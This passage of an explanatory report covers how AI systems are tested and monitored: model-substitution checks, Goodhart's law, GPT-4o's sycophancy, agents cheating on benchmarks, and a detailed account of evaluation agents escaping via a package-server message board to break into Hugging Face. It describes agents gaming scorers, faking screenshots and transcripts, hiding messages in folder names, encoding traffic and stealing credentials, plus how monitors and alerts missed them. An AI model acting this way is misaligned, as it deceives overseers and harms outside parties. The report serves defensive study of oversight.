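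These tests have become more relevant as resellers have multiplied. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to eight model configurations at three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models. At one service, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official models' answers on mathematics and science questions, and a separate method for identifying models also suggested a mismatch. The researchers warn that passing the test does not prove a service is honest, because the test covers only the answers they sampled.

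A dishonest service could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. If it diverts a share s of them, the distance in Gao and colleagues' test shrinks to s² of its full value. At 10%, the distance is 1% as large, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) studies services that pass requests on to other companies' models. Its method tests for complete replacement and also estimates what share of requests went to a substitute. The researchers evaluated it on 16 models from 10 families.

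### When the system recognises the test

All of these methods assume that the system treats test prompts like any others. A provider that wants to deceive its customers could look for the tests and answer them with the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of model substitution, calls this scenario "benchmark evasion".

The cheapest tests are the easiest to recognise. Hardly any real user sends the letter "x" every hour and asks for a single token, and ten identical requests in a row also look unusual. Gao and colleagues' method works with prompts from the tester's own application. A tester who spreads these over several days and accounts would be much harder to spot, but would also pay more and wait longer. Being recognisable matters little when testing for accidental faults, such as a routing bug, because they don't depend on whether a prompt is a test. An operator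 checking their own servers can therefore use recognisable prompts.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. Rao and colleagues cite cases of this, which raises the suspicion that models behave differently in tests than in real use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had clearly detected that they were being scored, since they tried to trick the scorer. But detecting a test doesn't necessarily change a model's answers. It is unlikely to change how a model does arithmetic, though a model that recognises a safety test may well refuse a request that it would otherwise accept.

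An operator can measure the effect by writing each test prompt in two versions, one that looks like a benchmark question and one that looks like a user message. If the model succeeds on 90% of the first and 85% of the second, about 680 prompts of each kind are enough to detect the gap reliably. Finding no gap is weaker evidence, because the model may have identified both versions as tests.

An operator can avoid this problem by waiting until the model has answered real requests before picking which ones to check. When the model answers, nothing distinguishes those requests from the rest of the traffic. Someone then has to find out whether the answers were correct.

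## What happens to a metric when the system is optimised for it?

Companies often optimise their systems for measures that are easier to collect than checked answers, such as user ratings or the number of tasks an agent completes. A measure can track quality well while people only monitor it, but stop doing so once they use it to train, choose or pay for systems. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control.

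Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways a metric can fail when it is optimised. Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise it. Extreme scores may come from cases where the usual relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. An intervention can raise the score without affecting the goal. People or systems with goals of their own can also game the score deliberately. The remedies differ, so it helps to know which kind of failure is occurring.

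### Selecting for luck

Suppose a company scores many versions of a chatbot, and each score is the version's true quality plus a random error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the same variance. A version that scores +2 then has an expected quality of only +1:

expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error) = 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1

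A version with a high score probably scored well partly because it is good and partly through luck, even though nobody has cheated and the errors average out to zero across all versions. If the company tests that version again on fresh questions, it should expect a score of about +1.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is also the mildest form of Goodhart's law, because the version with the highest score is still the best choice and the company only overestimates how good it is. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, calls it the easiest form to beat because Bayes' rule gives the correction, as in the formula above.

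### When more selection does harm

Now suppose the score is exactly right for 99% of versions, but the other 1% have developed a behaviour, such as flattery, that gives them a score of +5 although their quality is −2. The table compares this metric with the noisy one when the company picks the version with the highest score.

| Versions compared | Noisy metric: winner's score | Noisy metric: winner's quality | Metric with a rare exploit: winner's score | Metric with a rare exploit: winner's quality |
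|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.87 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.09 | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.00 | −2.00 |

These are averages over many repetitions. With ten versions, the metric with the exploit gives slightly better results than the noisy one. With 1,000, choosing by it almost always gives a bad version. Yet it correlates better with quality across all versions (0.79 against 0.71), so a company that compared the two metrics in advance would probably choose the one with the exploit.

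El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a more general result. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter. If very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, the correlation can become negative, so that raising the score lowers quality. Their rough rule for such cases is that, with an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates may already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Hardly any measure of a chatbot's quality is that accurate, and training searches through far more possibilities than a company does when it compares 1,000 finished versions.

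*Embedded Agency* notes that this kind of failure is hard to foresee because behaviour changes sharply at the extremes. Someone who had tried the metric on ten versions would have had little reason to worry.

An intervention can also break the link between a metric and its goal without any extreme scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model (a model that learns to predict how people would rate an answer) may learn to favour length. Training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper's results don't cover deliberate gaming because the models in its experiments were too weak for it. Much stronger models now game tests regularly, but one of the best-documented failures did not involve deliberate gaming.

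### User approval: GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains model updates, including the one that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. That update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably increased the sycophancy because it sometimes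 favours agreeable answers.

For example, suppose 70% of the users who ask a chatbot for its opinion on their business plan have a good plan, and 90% of them give a thumbs-up when the chatbot praises it. The other 30% have a bad plan, and 40% of them approve of honest criticism while 80% approve of praise. An honest chatbot gets an approval rate of 75%. A chatbot that praises every plan gets 87%, but is wrong about the 30% of plans that are bad. Training on approval therefore pushes the model towards praising every plan, even though all the users gave sincere ratings.

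Before the launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small group of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy.

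OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they looked. In these tests, OpenAI usually measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new version had been trained partly to get better ratings, so these measures were likely to rise whether it had become more helpful or merely more flattering, and a good result did little to show which. The testers' impressions were vague, but the model had not been trained to please those testers. Their impressions are still easy to overrate in hindsight, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers have had similar misgivings about updates that turned out fine.

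The thumbs data's share of the damage is also uncertain. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested individually. Users' stored memories made the effect worse in some cases.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday, April 28, began restoring the old version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours.

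In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. This is probably a better proxy, since people sometimes discover later that they got bad advice. But someone who never finds out, or who comes to depend on the chatbot's approval, may stay satisfied for years.

In the second post, a few days later, OpenAI said it would change its launch process by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to hands-on testing and letting some users try new models early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. That commitment addresses the April decision most directly. The early trials may help less, because volunteers are not typical users and may like flattery just as much.

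### Engagement

Engagement metrics, such as clicks, time spent or messages sent, measure behaviour, so they are a less direct sign of users' opinions than ratings. They are easy to collect because the servers record them anyway, but they can go up for bad reasons. If a chatbot that used to solve a problem in one reply now needs four, the number of messages quadruples.

The recommendation systems of large platforms have mostly optimised for clicks, watch time and similar measures, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite research that links this to misinformation, polarisation and anger. They also simulate a simple user whose preferences change in response to recommendations, and find that optimising the metric can become harmful even in this basic setting. A test on stored data would miss the problem, because the people in the data had not yet been influenced by the new algorithm. An A/B test that lasts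 a few days may also miss it if preferences take months to change.

### Task completion

Many agent tasks have a checkable result, such as whether a program passes its tests. Such results seem to be a better metric than approval, but an agent can often pass the tests without writing a working program.

This made it nearly impossible to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human, not how long the agent runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

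METR counts it as cheating if a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

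| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person ten hours. It solves eight honestly, cheats on six and fails six. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers exclude the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 50% time horizon is therefore under ten hours by the first rule and over ten hours by the other two. If the success rate is still above 50% on the longest tasks in the set, the testers have to extrapolate, and the estimate can become very large.

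None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as success treats skill at finding loopholes as skill at programming. Excluding the attempts with cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. From the long-term trend, and from other test results supplied by OpenAI, METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI also had to approve the publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

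The problem extends beyond one model. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a policy commentary on the report, states that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that its figure is a minimum because it covers only the cheating METR found.

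A company dashboard that counts "tasks completed" has the same problem, and usually nobody is checking for cheating. It may count a task as complete when the tests pass, when a ticket closes or when the agent reports that it has finished. Suppose the dashboard credits one agent with 60 of 100 long tasks, but the agent cheated on 16% of those, and credits another with 55, all done without cheating. The first agent completed only about 50, but the dashboard ranks it higher. Requiring stricter evidence doesn't always help. In one incident in METR's report, an agent faked a screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that the work was done.

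The company can't simply subtract 16% from its own figure, because cheating rates vary enormously between models and tests:

- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks. As reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, they cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, without any prompting to do so. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds.
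- CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gives Claude Opus 5.5 a cheating probability of 11% and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.
- A tracker from the security company Gray Swan puts Claude Opus 5.5 at only 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives its range as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

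The two figures for Claude Opus 5.5 differ by a factor of almost three, so neither can be a fixed property of the model. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the task also affect how often models cheat. A company that wants to know how often its own agents cheat has to measure this on its own tasks.

### Who or what does the gaming

Training can produce gaming without anyone intending it. Many recent gains in AI reasoning came from training that rewards results a program can check. A model that finds a hidden answer key gets the same reward as one that solves the problem, so training makes both behaviours more likely. The effects then appear wherever people use the model, which is why GPT-4o's sycophancy reached all of ChatGPT's users within two days.

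Staff and vendors game metrics when their pay or reputation depends on them. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras to collect it. An AI vendor paid for each "resolved" conversation could do something similar if a conversation counts as resolved when the user doesn't write again within a day. Hiding the button that connects users to a human would raise the number of resolved conversations without any change to the model, because some users would give up. People can also influence a metric by changing its definition or leaving out awkward cases, which no analysis of the model's answers would reveal.

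An agent can also act on its scorer directly during a task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did this on a large scale. AISI saw a smaller attempt in a task that was impossible because AISI had misconfigured it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and this set off a security alert. An honest agent would have scored zero on that task, so ranking agents by completed tasks would have penalised honesty.

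Agents had interfered with operational measurements by 2025. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reports that METR found o3 trying to game the scoring in about 1–2% of test cases. In one timed test, o3 made its run times look extremely short while doing little or none of the computation. By contrast, when Anthropic traded quality for speed in Claude Code, the answers did arrive sooner.

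When and where the metric changes can sometimes distinguish these sources. A jump for every customer on the day of a new model release suggests training, while a jump after a new contract or definition, with the same model, suggests the staff or the vendor. If the agent succeeds much more often on tasks where it can reach the scorer's files than on similar tasks where it can't, it is probably acting on the scorer. Asking the agent is less reliable. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong in fewer than half of cases, and often presented it as permitted even when they admitted what they had done.

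The sources of optimisation pressure also reinforce each other. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods have a substantial influence. Training can therefore produce an agent that attacks its scorer, and a team whose bonus depends on completed tasks has little reason to check for this.

### Keeping a metric out of training

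The obvious remedy is to keep some metrics out of training, so that the model is never rewarded for them. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train the model to make its written reasoning look good, because that could teach it to hide its intentions. METR considered this practice one reason GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see.

OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a company that never trains on ratings will be slower to fix real faults.

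The separation can also fail without anyone noticing. A team that rejects a version because of a test, revises it and tries again is optimising for that test, even if the test never enters the training software. Suppose a sycophancy test wrongly passes 10% of sycophantic versions. If a team submits ten such versions and the errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. Keeping a second set of test questions for the final decision helps, but only until the team starts revising versions in response to that set too.

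Monitoring during training creates a similar risk. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that models may learn that evading the monitors is the most efficient way to get their reward. METR would become more worried if future models showed much less visible misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% could mean that OpenAI has largely solved the problem or that the model cheats in ways the test doesn't catch, though there is no public evidence that it hides its cheating.

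### Pairing metrics

Another remedy is to pair each target with a metric that should get worse if someone games the target. A company might track approval together with accuracy on questions where the honest answer is unwelcome, or completed tasks together with the share that users reopen.

If the company adds approval and accuracy together, the combined score becomes a new target. In the business plan example, a system that praises everything gains 12 points of approval and loses 30 points of accuracy, so it gets a higher combined score if approval counts three times as much. A fixed limit on the loss of accuracy would rule out that system whatever its approval rate.

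However, limits on counter-metrics cause false alarms. If a company checks ten independent counter-metrics and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless updates will trigger at least one alarm. A vendor can also game a counter-metric, for example by making it harder to reopen a task.

The biggest limitation of counter-metrics is that someone has to think of the harm first, and even a known harm may go untested. OpenAI knew about sycophancy and had research under way on related problems, but its launch process had no test for it.

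### Random human audits

Auditors who check a random sample of finished work can notice problems that nobody anticipated. They need only a small sample to find out whether cheating is common. If 16% of completed tasks involve cheating and the auditors recognise every case they see, they have a 97% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 20. If they recognise only half, the chance is still 81%.

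Measuring the rate takes more work. An estimate within about five percentage points requires about 210 checks, or 105 hours at half an hour each. Long tasks, where METR found so much cheating, take longer to check. If cheating occurs in only 1% of tasks, auditors need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

As with chatbot answers, the company should pick the sample only after the work is finished. If a vendor chooses the examples, the auditors learn little about the rest of the work. The auditors also have to examine the work itself. An auditor who looked only at the fake screenshot, without trying to open the web app, would have approved the task.

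Human judgement can have the same bias as the metric, because the thumbs-up ratings for flattering answers also came from people. An auditor reading someone else's conversation is probably less susceptible to the flattery, because it is aimed at another person, but may lack the knowledge to see that the advice was bad. Testing auditors on a few cases with known faults gives a rough estimate of how much they miss.

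Companies will want to train their models on auditors' findings, which are some of the best labels they have. This training fixes the faults that the auditors noticed, but it also rewards the model for work that gets past them. To limit the second effect, a company can train on some of the audited cases and have different people, using different checks, audit the next version.

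## What do activity records and security alerts reveal about AI agents?

An audit of finished work comes too late to stop an agent that breaks into another company's servers halfway through a task. To stop it, the operator needs a record of what the agent is doing, an alarm that goes off in time and a person who reads the alarm correctly. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested all three, and it is unusually well documented because OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR published detailed accounts.

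### What an operator can record

An operator can keep five main kinds of record about an agent, and a step in an attack can look like normal work in each of them.

| Record | What it contains | Why a harmful step can look ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Commands the agent ran, and their results | In a hacking test, the agent is supposed to run attacks |
| Network connections | Where data went, when and how much | The traffic may go through a server that the agent is allowed to use |
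| Credential use | Which account or key logged in, and where | A stolen key that still works produces a normal login |
| File changes | Files and folders the agent created, altered or deleted | A folder with a message in its name is still a folder |
| Written reasoning | The agent's notes to itself as it works | Agents often consider a forbidden step and then reject it |

A sequence of such steps can be much stronger evidence than any one of them. Suppose an operator checks each agent run for four events: an odd request to an internal server, a new folder there, a login with a key the operator did not issue, and an upload to an outside website. Each event occurs in 5% of harmless runs and in 90% of runs that end in a break-in, so each has a likelihood ratio of 18. If one run in 1,000 ends in a break-in, any single event raises the chance of a break-in to only 1.8%. If all four occur in the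 same run and are independent, the combined ratio is about 105,000, which raises the chance to 99%.

Real events are less independent than this. For example, when a file needed for a task is missing, an agent may search many places for it without breaking into anything.

A group of agents can also divide the sequence among themselves. On July 10, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face logins on the internet and shared them with the others. METR sampled 30 of the agents and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. If four agents each take one step, a monitor that examines them separately gets four weak signals instead of one strong one. The operator has to join the records by something the agents share, such as a key or a destination. At OpenAI, many research workloads used the same login for an internal server, so the login alone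 could not show which agent had used it.

### Two early warnings: May 26 and June 27

The internal server was Artifactory, which OpenAI ran so that agents could install software packages without a direct internet connection. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the server on May 12, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found the note and left their own, and they came to use the server as a message board.

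Agents first used the server to reach the internet on May 26. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI describes no attempt to contain the agents at this point. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board.

On the evening of June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the server. The next day, a security tool reported a port sweep in the research environment, meaning that something was trying many network ports to see which answered. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

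The sensor worked, and the alert came within 28 hours of the agents gaining administrator access. During a hacking test, a port sweep alone is weak evidence of an escape, because scanning ports is a normal part of hacking. But the responders had also found the message board, which the test did not call for. The first confirmed case of agents running their own code on the server came on June 29, more than a day after the alert.

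### The outage of July 4 and 5

Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the server and took it down. A monitoring alert followed on July 5. During the recovery, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They opened a security incident at 19:50 (all times are UTC), just under nine days after the agents gained that control and 40 days after the staff observation in May.

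An ordinary availability failure prompted OpenAI to take action that the security alert had not. The company took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after it opened the incident. Willison (2026), citing an OpenAI conference talk, reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company also deleted the agents' messages.

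The fixes OpenAI describes all concerned the server and access to it. The company reported the software flaw to the vendor and restarted its hacking evaluations on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents exploited a different flaw to reach the internet again.

Three earlier attempts on the rebuilt server had returned an error code. That afternoon, agents set up a new message board by writing messages into folder names, and the server returned a success code. An alarm based on failed requests would therefore have stopped firing when the agents began to succeed.

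### The intrusion of July 11 to 13

On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them used the new message board by July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or about nine a minute. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

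The agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on July 11. At 16:07 they ran their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

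OpenAI's account includes no alert on its own side during these three days. The next alert came more than eight days after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face.

### The alert of July 19 and the link on July 20

At 12:03 on July 19, almost six days after the last known action against Hugging Face, OpenAI's security tool reported unusual requests involving accounts and permissions. A separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert. OpenAI says this attack did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that day, the alert would not have occurred.

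Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began to stop the runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors, and took control of the machine running their container. Three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved a hacking challenge as intended.

OpenAI still did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had contacted the company on July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two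 of these credentials during its own response, and had also come across the address of OpenAI's package server in its investigation.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each had records of half the attack and had to compare them to see that it was the same attack. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the July 19 alert, but OpenAI could not have confirmed the link to Hugging Face from that alert alone.

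### Missing signals and misread ones

| Date | Signal at OpenAI | What went wrong | Days until the link on July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Staff observation | Incident leaders did not learn of the message board | 55 |
| June 27 | Port-sweep alert | Staff let the run continue | 23 |
| July 5 | Outage and alert | Staff repaired the server and restarted the tests | 15 |
| July 11 | No alert reported | No alarm covered the attack, or none went off | 9 |
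| July 19 | Alert on identity-related calls | The shutdown took more than five hours to begin | 1 |

The first three failures happened after a person or system at OpenAI had noticed the activity, so more sensitive sensors would not have prevented them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the July attack, however. The research model that drove the attack had trained while the first message board was active, so its agents might have tried the same thing in a later run.

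The failure of July 11 to 13 was different because the data had been recorded, but no alarm was connected to it. OpenAI and METR later reconstructed the attack from stored messages and transcripts.

Some simple measures might have served as warnings. A package server delivers software, so thousands of new folders with sentences for names should stand out. Failure rates on the test itself also indicated which runs were most likely to go wrong. OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluations include 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board.

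All of these indicators are easy to pick in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how many port sweeps or identity alerts its research environment produces when nothing is wrong, so nobody outside the company can calculate their likelihood ratios.

### How Hugging Face detected it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection of an attack to a system that uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in security telemetry. The system flagged the attack from a combination of signals, none of which was enough to reveal it alone.

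The last attacker action in the Hugging Face intrusion came at 14:14 on Monday, July 13, after the company's security team had cut off network access and more than 57 hours after the agents first extracted secrets. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several layers of security software produced signals during the attack, but the alerts' priority was not raised as it should have been. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that the response was slower because most of the attack fell on a weekend.

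The agents carried out about 7,700 of their 17,600 recorded actions on that Saturday. A person who ran one command a minute would need 16 eight-hour days to run that many. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* therefore recommends watching for machine accounts that behave like a very fast and tireless human. Speed is a much weaker signal inside an AI company, where thousands of agents doing legitimate work are just as fast.

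Hugging Face also had trouble reading what it had recorded. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic. Commercial language models refused to help decode it because their safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so the company used an open model on its own servers. According to Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), many of the actions are known only because staff recovered the agents' logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes the engineers' conclusion that AI attackers increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

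OpenAI can't count on a victim to find an attack this quickly. A portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June 2026, but OpenAI learned of it only in August, at least 32 days later, compared with nine days for Hugging Face. OpenAI's review of its own records also found that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter several accounts on other services. A review like this can find access that no alarm reported, but only after it has happened.

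### What written reasoning adds

Hugging Face had records of the agents' actions but not of their reasoning. It inferred that they were trying to steal the test's solutions, a natural reading because the break-in ended with the agents downloading them. METR, with a lot of help from AI, read about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning. It concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many were already confident that their own task had no solution.

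The agents' reasoning was often blunt. One agent that found the message board wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. A record of tool calls can't show whether an agent knew it was breaking the rules or misunderstood them, and the two cases need different remedies.

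The agents also planned openly to deceive the automated scorer, and some falsified parts of their transcripts, but they showed no sign of disguising their reasoning. METR thinks one reason may be that OpenAI keeps written reasoning out of training, so the agents had not learned to adjust it for whoever reads it.

Reading all the transcripts is expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of model access in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript, although some of that went on the message board and on experiments. Routine monitoring would cost far less because it needs one quick pass rather than an investigation. But the result depends on the classifier's instructions. With its classifier, METR found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. The classifier also missed some actual tampering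 that METR found in other ways.

A total count of violations can miss a change in how serious they are. When OpenAI went back over the reasoning from one of the research model's training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, had risen sharply.

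### Would the production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It had switched them off for ExploitGym to measure how well the models could hack. OpenAI bases this claim on tests of several quite different safeguards.

OpenAI's classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests, would plausibly have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers, but those flags would be little help in detecting an escape. Every ExploitGym task asks for hacking, so a classifier that flags hacking should flag the agents that stayed inside the test as well as those that left it, and its likelihood ratio for an escape would be close to 1. In a public product, the classifiers could still have prevented the attack by stopping the task before it began.

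In preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and software around the model reduced its tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original level. (OpenAI attributes a similar figure to ChatGPT's setup in one place and to Codex's in another.) These safeguards also prevent attacks rather than detect them. Even with such a large reduction, 1% of the 700 attackers in July would still be seven, and a single agent was enough to find the 14 logins and share them.

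The test closest to the claim used "auto-review", a Codex feature in which a second model checks any tool call that needs elevated permissions. OpenAI ran it on recorded transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. An attack takes many steps, so a reviewer can miss many of them and still detect the attack. If a reviewer caught only 60% of dangerous actions and its errors were independent, the chance of it missing ten in a row would be about 1 in 10,000.

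False alarms accumulate in the same way. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool calls, a harmless session with 500 reviewed calls has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm. OpenAI doesn't report a false alarm rate, an exact detection rate, or the number of transcripts it tested. A replay also can't show what the agents would have done after the reviewer blocked their first attempt, and these agents were trained to be persistent. METR notes that agents could post to the message board with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages. A reviewer that checks only calls with elevated permissions might never have seen those posts.

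The tests make it likely that the same attack would have been much harder from inside OpenAI's public products. They don't show how reliably the safeguards would detect a new attack. METR did not assess the safeguards' effectiveness because that was outside the agreed scope of its investigation.

### Monitoring since the attack

Before July, OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning focused on employees' use of coding agents, not on research runs like ExploitGym. The company has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its frontier models, and wants to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The monitors examine reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to bypass security controls.

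OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If on-call staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule addresses the misreadings more directly than better detection would. On June 27, responders confirmed that the port sweep was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the run. On July 19, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come before the agents read the 956 secrets.

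OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The timing is plausible, since the new message board appeared two and a half days before the breach and the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI has not published the test behind this claim, or the new monitors' detection and false alarm rates. It also improved its searches for this type of behaviour after studying the incident, so a good result on the same incident is weak evidence that the system would catch a different one.

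The false alarm rate matters more now that an unresolved alert stops research. Suppose OpenAI runs 20,000 agents and each false alarm takes half an hour to check. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per agent, staff would spend 10 hours on 20 alerts. At 5.6%, the rate of the language-model judge in *StepShield*, they would spend 560 hours on 1,120 alerts. They would probably then raise the alert threshold or ignore alerts.

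Tripwires could make much of this work unnecessary, and OpenAI is adding some. A common one is a fake credential that no legitimate task uses, left where an intruder would look. Harmless activity almost never triggers it, so its likelihood ratio can be very high. It can't detect an agent that never touches it, including one that finds a working key elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did on the public internet.

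## Can a monitored system falsify its own records?

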